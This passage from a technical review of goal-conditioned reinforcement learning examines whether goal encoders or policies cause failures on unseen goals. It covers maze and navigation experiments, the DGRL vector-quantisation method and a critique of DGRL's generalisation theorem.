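| Four-legged, medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to +9.7) |
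| Four-legged, large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.2) |

In six of the nine comparisons, the interval includes zero. In the other three, the exact vectors did better twice and worse once. Over the five GCIVL tasks, mean success was 48% with exact vectors and 51% with learned ones.

Some of these intervals are too wide to show much. For CRL in the large point maze, the interval runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 34. The result for CRL with the four-legged robot in the large maze is more informative, because its interval includes gains of at most about 2 points.

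Sakib and colleagues then degraded the exact vectors in the large four-legged maze by adding increasing amounts of noise, either to all the distances or only to the furthest quarter. They scored how well the noisy vectors still ranked goals by distance, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. With the most noise in the furthest quarter, this score fell from 1.00 to −0.41 for distant goals, a partial reversal, but stayed at 0.997 for near ones. Success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL, which is within the variation between runs.

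None of the 16 noisy settings changed success by more than 7.6 points. The experimenters had set a tolerance of 5 points, but they acknowledge that several of their intervals extend beyond it, so a modest effect is still possible. In the large point maze with CRL, success was 43.0% without noise and between 14.7% and 31.5% with it. They draw no conclusion from this because they had only two runs at each noise level and the runs without noise varied widely.

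### Whether the test goals were really new

In a more extreme test, Sakib and colleagues replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each maze cell. Four-legged agents trained with GCIVL on these random codes succeeded in 31.9% of episodes in the large maze, about the same as with exact or learned vectors. The policy apparently needed little information beyond which cell was the goal.

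This result also suggests that training had covered the test goals. The benchmark describes its five test goals as held out, but the training goals were positions from the recorded journeys, in which the robot kept travelling to random locations. A random code for one cell contains no information about neighbouring cells, so an agent can't interpret a code it hasn't trained on. Agents with random codes would hardly have matched the others if the test cells had been missing from training. At most, the test goals were new in the same sense as an untried spot on the fruit agent's tray.

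The goals were also coordinates rather than pictures, and the program found the exact and random vectors by looking up those coordinates in a table, which involves no learned perception. Goals in the same cell shared a vector, but the experimenters never deliberately gave the same vector to goals in different parts of the maze. They therefore didn't test collisions, the fault most clearly caused by the encoder. It is still unknown how often encoders produce collisions for new goals, and experiments in these mazes can't be used to find out.

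### Changing the state input

Only two of the 29 numbers in the four-legged robot's state give its position. Sakib and colleagues added a code for the robot's current cell. Using exact distances as the code more than doubled GCIVL's success in the large maze, to 64.7%. Random codes scored 6.8 points higher than exact distances, though that difference could be noise. With CRL, exact distances raised success from 80.8% to 89.9%.

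These codes require a map of the maze, so the experimenters also tried features that need only the robot's coordinates x. They added

sin(2πBx) and cos(2πBx),

where B is a fixed table of random numbers. This produces 256 extra inputs, which make different positions easier for the network to tell apart. GCIVL's success in the large maze rose from 32.2% to 83.9%, and it roughly doubled in the humanoid maze. A larger policy network made no difference, and rescaling the coordinates without adding the waves cut success to 7.1%. Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why the features help.

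This is direct evidence that the accuracy of the goal representation was not the main limit on these agents. A better goal encoder would have helped them little, though someone who saw them fail in two thirds of episodes might easily have blamed the encoder.

However, the goal input did matter. Sakib and colleagues conclude that a random code does not help when used for the goal but more than doubles success when added to the state. They compared the random goal code with other codes, but the random state code with no code. When GCIVL received the raw goal instead of a code, it succeeded in only 15.7% of episodes. Compared with raw inputs, a random code raised success by about 16 points for the goal and about 40 points for the state. Even with the position features, replacing the raw goal with the learned vector raised success from 71.0% to 83.9%.

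The result also depended on how the policy combined its inputs. The standard design joins the state and the goal vector into one list. Sakib and colleagues tried cross-attention, which weights each part of the goal vector according to the state. With cross-attention in both the policy and the value function, success rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact vectors, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with learned vectors. So the exact vectors contained useful information that the standard policy had not used. The comparison may slightly favour the exact vectors, because each of their numbers is the distance from one landmark, which suits the way cross-attention splits up the vector.

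An earlier experiment by Park and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They gave agents exact distances in a puzzle where pressing a button also switches its neighbours, and the agents learned faster and solved more. But they changed the state and goal inputs together, so the improvement could have come from either change. Sakib and colleagues describe this result as exact vectors beating learned ones, but Park and colleagues compared the exact vectors with the puzzle's original inputs.

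The state-side gains didn't appear in robot-arm tasks or in the point mazes, where position already makes up most of the input. Sakib and colleagues haven't tested the position features on agents that take images as input.

### Tests with pictures

Encoders have far more opportunity to misread goals given as pictures. Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026), in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, tested drones that had to fly to the viewpoint from which a goal photograph was taken. One comparison system was a conventional controller that steers by matching points in its camera image with points in the photograph. They gave it either exact matches from the simulator or matches found by the standard SIFT algorithm.

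In 1,000 flights across 100 buildings, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second, the controller succeeded in 74.6% of flights with exact matches and 40.8% with SIFT. With SIFT, 566 flights ran out of time, nearly all because the drone had stalled, typically about 5 metres from the goal. The better goal information from exact matches cut this number to 2 but exposed a problem with crashes, which rose from 26 with SIFT to 252.

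The controller was the same in both conditions, so this is a cleaner replacement test than the maze experiments. But SIFT is a hand-designed algorithm, not a learned encoder, and the version with exact matches also received depth information for the goal photograph. Matching involves both pictures, so the test can't separate misreading the goal from misreading the scene. *G²WAM* (2026) has the same limitation. Using true positions and movements improved one measure of a navigating agent's path predictions by 73.9%, compared with 39.1% for estimated ones, but the true values covered both the goal and the agent.

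The design of a learned encoder can greatly affect how often agents reach their goals. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) compared ways of encoding the goal picture, testing agents in 14 buildings not used in training. Agents that encoded the goal and the camera image separately succeeded in at most about 13% of episodes, while agents with a pre-trained encoder that compares parts of the two pictures succeeded in 81.7%. Park and colleagues found a similar difference in picture versions of two puzzles. Their agents scored 0% on both with separate encoding, and 22% and 65% when the two pictures went into the network together.

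These low scores may come from a failure to learn, which isn't goal misgeneralisation, rather than a failure to generalise. When Monaci and colleagues trained the comparing encoder from scratch, the agent scored 0%, although the same design could do the task after pre-training.

Monaci and colleagues also moved parts between agents. Some agents had trained in a simulator where they could slide along walls, and others in one where hitting a wall stopped them. One type of agent trained under the stricter rule had a success rate of 31.7%. When they kept a sliding agent's encoder and trained a new policy under the stricter rule, the success rate was 38.5%. When they kept the sliding agent's policy and trained a new encoder, it was at most 6.1%. This suggests that the encoder accounted for some of the difference, but it doesn't show that the sliding agent's policy was bad. They think it is very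 hard to train a new encoder to suit an existing policy.

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested agents that had learned to find a particular object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. Without changing the agents or moving anything, they replaced the object with a different one of the same type, or changed the surfaces of the walls, floors and ceilings. For an agent whose vision was trained only by its rewards, the success rate fell from 94% to 58% with the new object and to 59% with the new surfaces. Across eight types of agent, the average success rate was 86% with a new object and 66% with new surfaces.

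So the surroundings usually mattered more than the goal, as in the mazes. But because each house had one fixed goal and the agents received no picture of it, this experiment tested how they recognised the goal in the scene, not how they read a command.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that the combined effect of several faults can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For the agent trained only on rewards, five changes reduced performance by a total of 94 points when made one at a time, but by only 64 when made together. For another agent, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate ones. It therefore makes little sense to attribute 40% of an agent's failures to the encoder and 60% to the policy.

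Recording where each attempt goes wrong takes less work than intervening. In *AnyImageNav*, for example, 31.6% of failed episodes ended with the agent in the right area but with a wrong estimate of its position relative to the goal. The wrong estimate is a likely cause of these failures, but the figure doesn't show how many of the episodes would have succeeded with a correct one.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

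A decisive test would give new goals, as pictures, to an agent that did well in training. The experimenter would then replace the goal input and the state input separately, without retraining.

This requires vectors with a known meaning. Suppose one encoder outputs the kind, colour and position of the fruit in the goal picture, and another does the same for each fruit on the tray. The policy learns to act on these outputs. The experimenter then asks for the green apple and replaces one or both outputs with the correct values. For each fault the agent might have, the made-up figures below give the percentage of trials in which it would deliver the green apple.

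| Goal report | Tray report | Goal encoder at fault | Tray encoder at fault | Both encoders at fault | Policy at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| encoder's | encoder's | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| true | encoder's | 90 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| encoder's | true | 2 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| true | true | 90 | 90 | 90 | 2 |

One pattern could be confusing. If both encoders make the same mistake, the agent may succeed until the experimenter corrects one of them.

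The experimenter should also count the pears to detect pursuit of the old goal. The test should cover every sort of new goal, from the red apple under a yellow lamp to the blue plum, because the encoder may cause failures on some and not others.

Most encoders don't produce vectors with such a clear meaning. For these, the experimenter could vary the training data instead, adding green apples to the encoder's training, the policy's, both or neither. If adding them to the encoder's training alone corrects the agent's behaviour, the encoder was at fault. This test requires training several agents, but it works with any encoder that is trained separately from the policy.

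Existing robots could support the first version. *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in which one network predicts where the gripper should go next and a separately trained policy moves it there. Because the goal is a set of points in space, an experimenter could replace a wrong prediction with the right one and keep the same policy. However, the predicting network chooses intermediate goals from a written instruction, not from a picture of the final goal.

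The learned drone policy of Nascivera and colleagues is closer to being suitable for this test. It reaches the goals shown in new photographs in 82.3% of flights. Its encoder first learned to reproduce the vectors that a "teacher" network computed from the drone's true motion and position relative to the goal, and its policy started as a copy of the teacher's. Giving the policy the teacher's vectors during failed flights would show how many of those failures came from misreading the pictures. Later training adjusted the encoder and policy together, so the experimenter would first have to check that the policy could still use the teacher's vectors. Each vector also combines the goal with the drone's own motion, so testing the goal encoder alone would require correcting only the part that describes the goal.

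## Discretising goal representations

A goal encoder with one output for the kind of fruit and another for its colour would make faults easier to find, and it might also prevent some of them. Islam and colleagues try to get a learned encoder to divide its output in a similar way. Their method, DGRL, cuts the goal vector into segments and replaces each segment with the closest entry in a finite list. They hope an unfamiliar goal will then be encoded as a new combination of familiar entries, instead of a vector the policy has never trained on.

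### From a goal vector to a list of codes

Replacing a vector with the closest entry in a finite list is known as vector quantisation, a technique that engineers have long used in signal processing. The list is the codebook, and its entries are codes. In 2017, van den Oord and colleagues put a codebook between the encoder and the decoder of an autoencoder, so that the decoder had to redraw each picture from codes alone. DGRL builds on their design:

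1. The encoder turns the goal picture into a vector z of m numbers.
2. The program cuts z into G segments of equal length, c₁ to c_G.
3. It compares each segment with the L codes in the codebook, e₁ to e_L, and finds the nearest: oᵢ = argmin_j ‖cᵢ − e_j‖.
4. It joins the chosen codes in order to form a new vector, z_q.
5. The policy receives z_q in place of z.

All segments share one codebook, so the same code can mean different things in different positions. With L codes and G segments, there are L^G possible combinations.

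Suppose the codebook has three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder gives a goal the vector (0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8), where the bar separates the two segments. The first segment is 0.14 from (1, 0), 0.91 from (1, 1) and 1.27 from (0, 1). The second is 0.28 from (0, 1), 0.82 from (1, 1) and 1.13 from (1, 0). Each segment is replaced by its nearest code, so the policy receives (1, 0 | 0, 1), one of 3² = 9 possible combinations.

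A picture of the same goal under a different lamp might have the vector (0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9). It snaps to the same two codes, so the change in lighting doesn't change the goal the policy receives. This works only if the change doesn't push a segment across the boundary between codes. A first segment of (0.9, 0.49) snaps to (1, 0), while (0.9, 0.51) snaps to (1, 1), so a difference of 0.02 in the vector becomes a difference of 1 in the code.

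During training, the encoder's outputs and the codes have to move towards each other. The commitment loss moves the encoder:

(β/G) Σᵢ ‖cᵢ − sg(e_{oᵢ})‖²

Here sg, the stop-gradient, makes the training program treat the code as a fixed number, and β sets the strength of the pull. In the example, the squared distances are 0.02 and 0.08, so the loss is 0.05β. A moving average updates each chosen code:

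e_{oᵢ} ← η e_{oᵢ} + (1 − η) cᵢ

With η = 0.99, the code (1, 0) moves to (0.999, 0.001) after this goal. Islam and colleagues say that β controls how strongly the codes move towards the encoder's outputs, but in their formula β affects the encoder and η affects the codes. The more usual loss, which *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) gives in full, has separate terms for the encoder and the codes.

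Snapping also makes it harder to train the encoder through the policy or the decoder. A small change in a segment usually leaves the chosen code the same, so the encoder gets no gradient from later errors. The standard solution, which *Remember what you did?* (2026) uses for a robot's memory, is to pass on c + sg(e − c), where c is the segment before snapping, e is the chosen code and sg blocks gradients. This equals e when the network runs, but during training gradients pass back to the encoder as if there had been no snapping.

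Islam and colleagues train the codebook on states as well as goals, so it can learn codes for things that no user requested. They say the policy receives both the state and the goal in discrete form, but their sample code for the robot tasks discretises only the goal when choosing an action.

### Green apples as new combinations

Islam and colleagues argue that a finite set of codes makes unseen goals easier to handle, because the policy can learn what each code means and then interpret new combinations of them. The conference version of their paper is titled *Discrete Compositional Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

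In the green apple example, suppose the first segment records the kind of fruit and the second its colour. The red apple then gets the codes "apple, red", the pear gets "pear, green", and the green apple gets "apple, green". No training goal had this combination, but the policy has trained on both codes. An encoder with separate continuous outputs for kind and colour would already give the green apple nearly the same values for each part as in training, and snapping makes them exactly the same.

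For this to happen, the encoder has to put kind and colour into different segments. The algorithm doesn't make it do so, because it only cuts the vector at fixed positions. Since apples were always red and pears always green, the encoder could use the first segment for "red apple or green pear" and the second for the lamp. Islam and colleagues leave the question of whether they can enforce compositionality to future work.

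The policy also has to use the codes correctly. It has trained on only two combinations, and could have earned full reward on both by using only the colour code. It would then fetch the pear when asked for the green apple, with or without snapping.

Islam and colleagues show that segments can specialise. In one test, they trained an autoencoder on coloured handwritten digits, using two segments of 15 numbers each and 256 codes. They then replaced one segment with zeros and had the decoder redraw the digit. One segment carried mostly the digit's shape and the other mostly its colour.

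A second demonstration used pictures of a real robot arm, filmed beside a lamp and a television playing a video. The autoencoder represented each picture with eight codes. Changing one code turned the lamp orange in the redrawn picture, and changing another made the arm point left. The decoder had never trained on some of the resulting combinations, such as an orange lamp with a person in the background.

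This is the most direct evidence that the codes can recombine. But the decoder only had to draw the new combination, while a policy has to act on it. The lamp and television also changed independently in the training pictures, which would have helped the autoencoder separate them. Colour and kind don't vary independently in the fruit agent's training goals.

### Goals with no matching code

Snapping happens after the encoder has produced its vector, so it can't undo a collision. If the green apple and the pear have the same vector, their segments are the same and snap to the same codes. Snapping can also merge vectors that were different.

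It can also make a near-collision complete. In the two-dimensional example, the colour-reliant encoder put the pear at (0, 1) and the green apple at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the whole vector is a single segment, and the codebook has only two codes, one for each training goal. The green apple then snaps to the pear's code. With continuous vectors, practice on green apples could have taught the policy to use the small difference. With snapping, the policy never receives that difference, so either the encoder or the codebook has to change. (Training with a codebook does change the encoder, and might happen to move the two fruits apart. But the commitment loss itself only pulls each vector towards its current code.)

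The blue plum is a more worrying case. The encoder put it at (3, 2.5), far from both the red apple's code (3.20 away) and the pear's (3.35 away), but it still snaps to the red apple because that code is nearer. Without snapping, the three example policies each responded to the plum differently, and one reached for empty air. With snapping, all three receive the red apple's code, (1, 0), and fetch the red apple.

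Discretisation can therefore turn a capability failure into goal misgeneralisation, though this is an inference from how snapping works, and none of the experiments with DGRL tested it. If so, discretisation could raise the success rate on new goals while making the agent pursue old goals more competently when it still fails. Whether that is a good trade depends on the task. An arm that swings at empty air may break something, but its user will notice the failure more easily than if the arm competently pursued an old goal.

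Snapping also removes a sign that a goal is unfamiliar. Training goals lie very close to their codes, whereas the plum is 3.20 away from its code. A designer can record this distance, but the policy receives only the code.

Separate factors solve the problem for some new goals. Suppose there is one segment for kind, with codes for apple and pear, and another for colour, with codes for red and green. The green apple gets a correct representation of its own. The plum still doesn't, because neither "plum" nor "blue" has a code. Its kind has to come out as apple or pear and its colour as red or green, which gives four possible results:

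- "apple, red" or "pear, green", in which case the agent competently fetches an old goal
- "apple, green" or "pear, red", in which case training hasn't settled what the agent does.

So factors avoid the false match when every attribute of the new goal has a code and the encoder puts each attribute in its own segment. The codebook also learns from the agent's camera images, so a plum could have a code if plums were often on the tray during training, even though nobody asked for one. The policy would still have to learn what to do with that code.

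With more factors, an unfamiliar goal is less likely to match a training goal exactly. If the network used two codes in each of 16 segments, there would be 65,536 combinations, and the fruit agent would have trained on only two. But a policy that depends on just a few of the segments will act the same way for thousands of these combinations.

Discrete codes make collisions easier to find. A program could encode pictures of a hundred different goals and list the ones with identical codes, which the policy can't tell apart. Continuous vectors are almost never exactly equal, so a designer has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as a collision. Islam and colleagues don't report how many of their test goals share a code.

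### How many codes and factors to use

If there are fewer combinations than goals, some goals have to share one. A maze with 36 cells, for example, needs at least 36. With four codes, one segment provides 4 combinations, two provide 16 and three provide 64.

More segments also allow finer distinctions with fewer codes. Suppose the goal is a position on a table, with ten levels from left to right and ten from front to back. A single segment needs 100 codes to represent every position, while two segments, one for each direction, can do so with ten. The codebook also shrinks, because each code only has to be as long as a segment. With vectors of 64 numbers and 256 codes, the codebook holds 16,384 numbers with one segment and 1,024 with 16.

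Too many segments cause the opposite problem. Suppose a change of lamp has a 2% chance of pushing any given segment across a boundary, independently of the others. With four segments, all the codes stay the same 92% of the time. With 16 segments this falls to 72%, and with 32 to 52%. At that point, snapping would fail to give the policy the old combination for about half of all new pictures of an old goal.

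Islam and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 factors and report that 16 worked best. In their tests with a simulated four-legged robot, which went up to 32 factors, the best number varied by task, but 4, 8 and 16 generally did better than 2 or 32, as expected if both problems occur. Islam and colleagues give the number of codes, L, only for the coloured digits, so readers can't calculate how many combinations the agents had.

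The codebook may also contain many more codes than the system uses. Training updates only the code nearest to each segment, so a code that starts far from every segment may never move. *GPC* (2026), which uses a codebook to control simulated bodies, lists poor use of the codes as one reason these systems are hard to train. Common remedies are moving-average updates, which DGRL uses, and periodically restarting unused codes. *VQEL* (2025), in which agents develop a language by playing games, similarly retires stale codes.

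If a network with 256 codes and two segments uses only three codes in each segment, it has 9 combinations instead of 65,536. Unused codes also weaken the argument about new goals, because a plum's segment might lie closest to a code that no training goal used. The policy would then receive the kind of unfamiliar vector that discretisation was meant to prevent. Islam and colleagues suggest further research on code coverage.

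### Experiments with DGRL

Islam and colleagues present a theorem and also report experiments in which they added discrete goals to existing agents. In several of the experiments, a higher-level policy chooses subgoals for a lower-level policy to reach, as in the earlier methods HRAC and RIS.

| Task | Where the policy's goals come from | Comparison | Result with DGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes shown as images | the environment | Q-learning agent with continuous goals | fewer steps to solve four unseen goals |
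| Key corridor | a "teacher" network | the same agent without DGRL, scoring 0.93 | 0.96 with 16 factors, 0.70 with 8 |
| Key and chest | a higher-level policy | HRAC | faster learning with more factors, worse with fewer |
| Four-legged robot with obstacles | a higher-level policy | HRAC | higher success rate |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | the environment, with subgoals from a higher-level policy | RIS | faster learning |
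| Robot arm pushing a puck, seen in images | the environment, with subgoals from a higher-level policy | RIS | better with 8 or 16 factors, failure with 4 |

Each result comes from three training runs. In the key corridor, where the agent must find a key to open a locked room, the margins of error are 0.01 for the agent with 16 factors and 0.06 for the one without DGRL, so the two may perform equally well. The drop to 0.70 with 8 factors is much clearer, though that score has a margin of error of 0.16.

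For the key and chest task, the paper gives both the worse and the better number of factors as "G = 0". This must be a misprint, so it is unclear which two values were meant.

Trying several numbers of factors also gives DGRL more chances to beat the baseline. If discretisation made no difference, the best of four settings would still beat a single baseline 80% of the time, because each of the five would be equally likely to come first. The maze results are more convincing on this point because, in one maze, the agents with 4, 8 and 16 factors all did better than the agent with continuous goals.

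The arm's failure with four factors shows that the number of factors can matter a lot. The arm may have failed because snapping four long segments loses too much detail about where the puck should go, but Islam and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Which experiments tested new goals

Only the image-maze experiments clearly tested the policy on goals it hadn't been given in training. In the obstacle tasks, the final target was always the same point. In the four-legged robot's mazes, training drew targets at random from the whole maze, and the test used a fixed start and target that were hard to connect. These experiments show that agents with discrete goals can learn faster or solve longer tasks, but they provide little evidence about misread goals.

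A lower-level policy faces new subgoals as its higher-level policy learns, and snapping may suit this case especially well. A half-trained higher-level policy can propose a vector that corresponds to no state, and the codebook replaces it with one the lower-level policy may be able to interpret. If the replacement is bad, the higher-level policy earns less reward and can learn to propose something else. When a user shows the fruit agent a picture of a plum, no such training signal teaches the user to choose a different goal image after a bad replacement.

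The unseen-goal test used a 6-by-6-cell spiral maze, which the agent saw as an 80-by-80-pixel image. The policy trained on 8 or 16 goals and then had to reach four others. Sixteen goals cover at least 44% of the cells, so most test goals must have been near a training goal. The encoder had probably seen the test positions during training, so the experiment mainly tested whether the policy could use familiar-looking representations for goals it hadn't practised.

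The two agents also received different exploration bonuses, based on matching codes for the discrete agent and on cosine distance for the continuous one. Islam and colleagues attribute the faster learning with 16 factors to a better bonus. To isolate the effect of the representation, they could have trained a discrete agent without the bonus, or given the continuous agent a bonus based on codes that its policy never received.

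If the spiral maze is a single corridor and the agent starts at one end, it can ignore its goal and still pass every possible goal by walking to the other end. The number of steps would then partly measure how readily an agent keeps walking. None of the experiments measured which goal the agent pursued, so they can't show whether DGRL made agents more or less likely to pursue old goals.

### Why discrete representations might help

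Discrete representations could improve learning for reasons unrelated to new combinations. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) used small grid worlds to study why these representations help, discretising the agent's observations rather than its goals.

In one set of experiments, a network learned to predict what would happen next. A small network predicted rare events, such as picking up a key, better from discrete inputs than from continuous ones. The difference disappeared when the network was large enough. So the continuous inputs contained the essential information but were harder for a small network to use.

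Meyer and colleagues then compared writing the same codes as snapped vectors, as in DGRL, and as "one-hot" lists, which have a 1 in the chosen code's position and 0 everywhere else. For the earlier example with three codes, (1, 0 | 0, 1) would become (1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0). The two forms carry the same information, but the one-hot lists led to far better predictions. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably comes from the inputs being binary and mostly zero, and may not come from discreteness itself.

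DGRL gives its policy code vectors, the form that did worse in this comparison. The comparison did not include continuous vectors, and it tested predicting events, so the result may not hold for choosing actions. A simple experiment could check this by giving a goal-conditioned policy one-hot lists in place of the code vectors. If performance rose sharply, the form of the input would matter more than which goals share a code.

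The same study tested how well agents adapted when the layout changed every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per layout for agents with four kinds of representation.

| Representation | Room with walls to cross | Room with a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only by the agent's rewards | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Continuous but mostly zeros | 574 | 1,033 |
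| Discrete, as one-hot lists | 674 | 1,324 |

Making continuous vectors mostly zero gave about two thirds of the improvement that discrete vectors gave in the first room, and about a third in the second. The discrete encoder's reconstruction error also rose less when the layout changed, which suggests that it generalised better to the new scenes. But it learned more slowly at the start, and these results come from agents that began learning to act only after their encoders had trained. The goal's position never changed, so the experiment tested new surroundings but not new goals.

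*Remember what you did?* gives some support for discretisation in a more realistic setting. It reports that a robot policy generalised worse when it received its memory of past events as a continuous vector, so the paper's method replaces each memory vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. A continuous memory contains fine detail about the journeys in the training data, and the policy can learn to depend on that detail. A continuous goal vector could cause the same problem.

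### Later work on discrete goals

Later methods have mostly used codes to plan a route through subgoals. *Navigation with QPHIL* (Canesse, Petitbois and colleagues, 2024) uses a codebook to divide a maze into zones. Given the final goal, a planner predicts a sequence of zones to pass through, and a lower-level policy moves the agent from each zone to the next.

Canesse and colleagues make the zones useful by adding a contrastive loss, which encourages the encoder to give the same code to states close together in time and different codes to states far apart in time. This matters in a maze with thin walls, where two points can have almost the same coordinates and still be a long walk apart. DGRL's contrastive training similarly relates nearby states from the same trajectory.

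They tested the method with a four-legged robot in mazes of increasing size, with eight training runs for each version. The table compares it with HIQL, a similar method with continuous subgoals. Each cell gives the success rates on two datasets for the better version of each method.

| Maze | Discrete zones | Continuous subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 92.0% and 90.8% | 87.0% and 89.9% |
| Large | 88.0% and 80.5% | 86.1% and 88.2% |
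| Ultra | 64.5% and 70.3% | 56.0% and 52.9% |
| Extreme | 50.0% and 39.5% | 22.8% and 21.9% |

The advantage is clear only in the two biggest mazes. Part of it comes from using the codes to create extra training routes, which has nothing to do with reading goals. If two recorded journeys pass through the same zone, the training program can join the start of one to the end of the other, making a route that the robot never took. Without these routes, success on the second dataset for the largest maze fell from 39.5% to 12.5%, below the method with continuous subgoals.

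Two papers from October 2026 also consider what a codebook should preserve. *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) discretises actions, and argues that codes trained to reproduce their inputs can be a poor basis for learning a policy. Its method instead trains codes to preserve which states the agent can reach. Goal codes could have the same problem. A codebook trained to reproduce the fruit agent's goal pictures may use many of its codes for the tablecloth, because the tablecloth fills most of each picture.

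*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a planner for robot arms, changes the rule for matching a goal to a code. Instead of the nearest vector, it picks

q_goal = argmin_q d(q, z_goal),

where d(q, z_goal) is the estimated number of times the planner must call the robot's controller to get from code q to the goal. This distance has a direction, since pushing a cup off a shelf can take fewer steps than putting it back. Its codes are representations of states from the recorded data, so each one stands for a situation that actually occurred.

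This rule would be less likely to match a goal to a code that merely looks similar. But it still relies on the encoder's vector for the goal, so two goals with the same vector would get the same code. It also always returns a code, even if the controller would struggle to reach the goal from any of the codes.

One problem with snapping is that a zone covers a whole area, so its code can't distinguish between two goals inside it. Canesse and colleagues avoid this by switching to a separate policy, which receives the original goal, once the robot has passed through the planned zones. For the fruit agent, a similar design might use codes to bring the arm to the right part of the tray, and the full goal vector to choose between the green apple and the pear. The second policy could use any difference the encoder had preserved, but it would also have to handle the plum's unfamiliar vector.

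## What the generalisation theorem for discrete goals proves

Islam and colleagues also support DGRL with a theorem that gives a lower bound on an agent's expected return on unseen goals. The bound has one fewer penalty subtracted when the goals are discrete, so they conclude that discretisation can improve the return on unseen goals. The proof works after small repairs, but it supports a narrower conclusion because it evaluates the discrete agent on the snapped goal instead of the goal the user asked for.

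### The statement

Write J(g) for the return an agent can expect when its goal is g, averaged over starting states. (The paper uses φ for this, the letter that usually stands for the encoder.) Let g₁ to g_n be the training goals, ρ the distribution that goals come from, and q(g) the goal after snapping. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training goals:

- continuous goals: E[J(g)] ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ J(gᵢ) − c√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − ω
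- discrete goals: E[J(q(g))] ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ J(q(gᵢ)) − c√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

The average return over all goals from ρ is at least the average return on the training goals, minus a sampling term that shrinks as the number of training goals grows. For continuous goals, the bound also subtracts ω.

To define ω, the proof sorts goals into groups by their codes. Group k contains every goal that snaps to the k-th combination of codes, and n_k of the training goals belong to it. Then

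ω = Σ_k (n_k/n) × (average J over the training goals in group k − average J over all goals in group k).

ω measures how much better the agent does on goals it has practised than on goals in general that have the same codes. The definition groups the continuous agent's goals by code even though that agent never receives the codes.

### The proof on a small example

Suppose the fruit agent has trained on eight goal pictures, five of red apples and three of green pears. In the long run, its user will ask for each fruit equally often. All the apple pictures snap to one combination of codes and all the pear pictures to another. The table gives made-up success rates for two agents.

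| Agent | Apple pictures in training | All apple pictures | Pear pictures in training | All pear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous goals | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Discrete goals | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The continuous agent averages 0.945 on its eight training pictures and 0.82 in the long run. The proof splits this 0.125 gap into two parts.

One part comes from the mix of goals. Apples made up 5/8 of the training pictures but make up only half of all requests. In general, if p_k is the long-run share of group k, the total error in the shares is Σ_k |n_k/n − p_k|. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, says that with probability at least 1 − δ this total is no more than

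√(2 ln(2^K/δ)/n),

where K is the number of code combinations that goals can receive. Multiplying by the highest possible return, M, gives the most that a wrong mix can cost. In the example, the wrong mix happens to make the continuous agent's training average 0.005 too low.

The other part, ω, comes from differences within groups. The continuous agent does 0.16 better on the apple pictures it practised on than on apple pictures in general, and 0.08 better on the pears, so ω is (5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.08)/8 = 0.13. The discrete agent receives the same codes for every apple picture, so it behaves the same way and gets the same return on all of them, and the difference within each group is zero. Its training average of 0.885 differs from its long-run average of 0.88 only because of the mix of apples and pears.

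The proof needs some repairs. It defines M as the highest return, but M should be the largest absolute value of the return. In the maze experiments, where the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 5 for reaching the goal, M could be negative. The argument that ω shrinks also omits an absolute value, which is easy to restore.

The third repair matters more because the inequality about shares holds only if the groups are fixed before anyone draws the training goals, and DGRL can learn its codebook from those same goals. In an extreme case, the codebook could give one code to all 10,000 training goals and another to everything else. The bound would then put the total error in the shares at about 0.04, but the actual error would be close to 2. Training the encoder and codebook beforehand on separate data would avoid this problem.

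### Which new goals the theorem covers

Nobody seems to have published a critique of this theorem, so the objections here come from reading the proof.

The inequality about shares also needs the training goals to be drawn independently from ρ, the distribution that the guarantee averages over. The theorem therefore covers unseen goals of the same kind as the training goals, such as a red apple under a new lamp. But the preprint's abstract claims a bound for "out-of-distribution" goals. In the abstract of the conference version, Islam and colleagues claim a bound only for "goals not observed during training", which fits the proof much better.

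If the user's training requests never include a green apple, the theorem guarantees nothing about how the agent handles a request for one. Even if green apples made up 1% of requests, failing on all of them would lower the agent's average success rate by only 0.01. The theorem applies to the maze experiments only if the experimenters picked the training positions at random from the positions they wanted the agent to reach. n is then 8 or 16, no matter how many times the agent practised reaching each position.

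The theorem also doesn't use the main argument for DGRL, which is that an agent can understand a new combination of familiar codes. The proof groups goals by their whole combination of codes. If "apple, green" never occurred in training, its group contains no training goals, and the proof allows for the worst possible return on it, even if the agent has practised with "apple" and "green" separately. More factors can only increase K, which loosens the bound, but the agents in the experiments generally did better with 16 factors than with one or two.

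Other papers include the change in distribution in their theory. *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2022) models it as a function that turns an input x into an altered input g_ε(x), with ε random, and proves that discretisation can reduce the error under such changes. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) derives a theory for goals from outside the training distribution. It tests its method on 17 tasks with such goals and 9 with goals from the training distribution, the only kind that the DGRL theorem covers.

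### Success at the wrong goal

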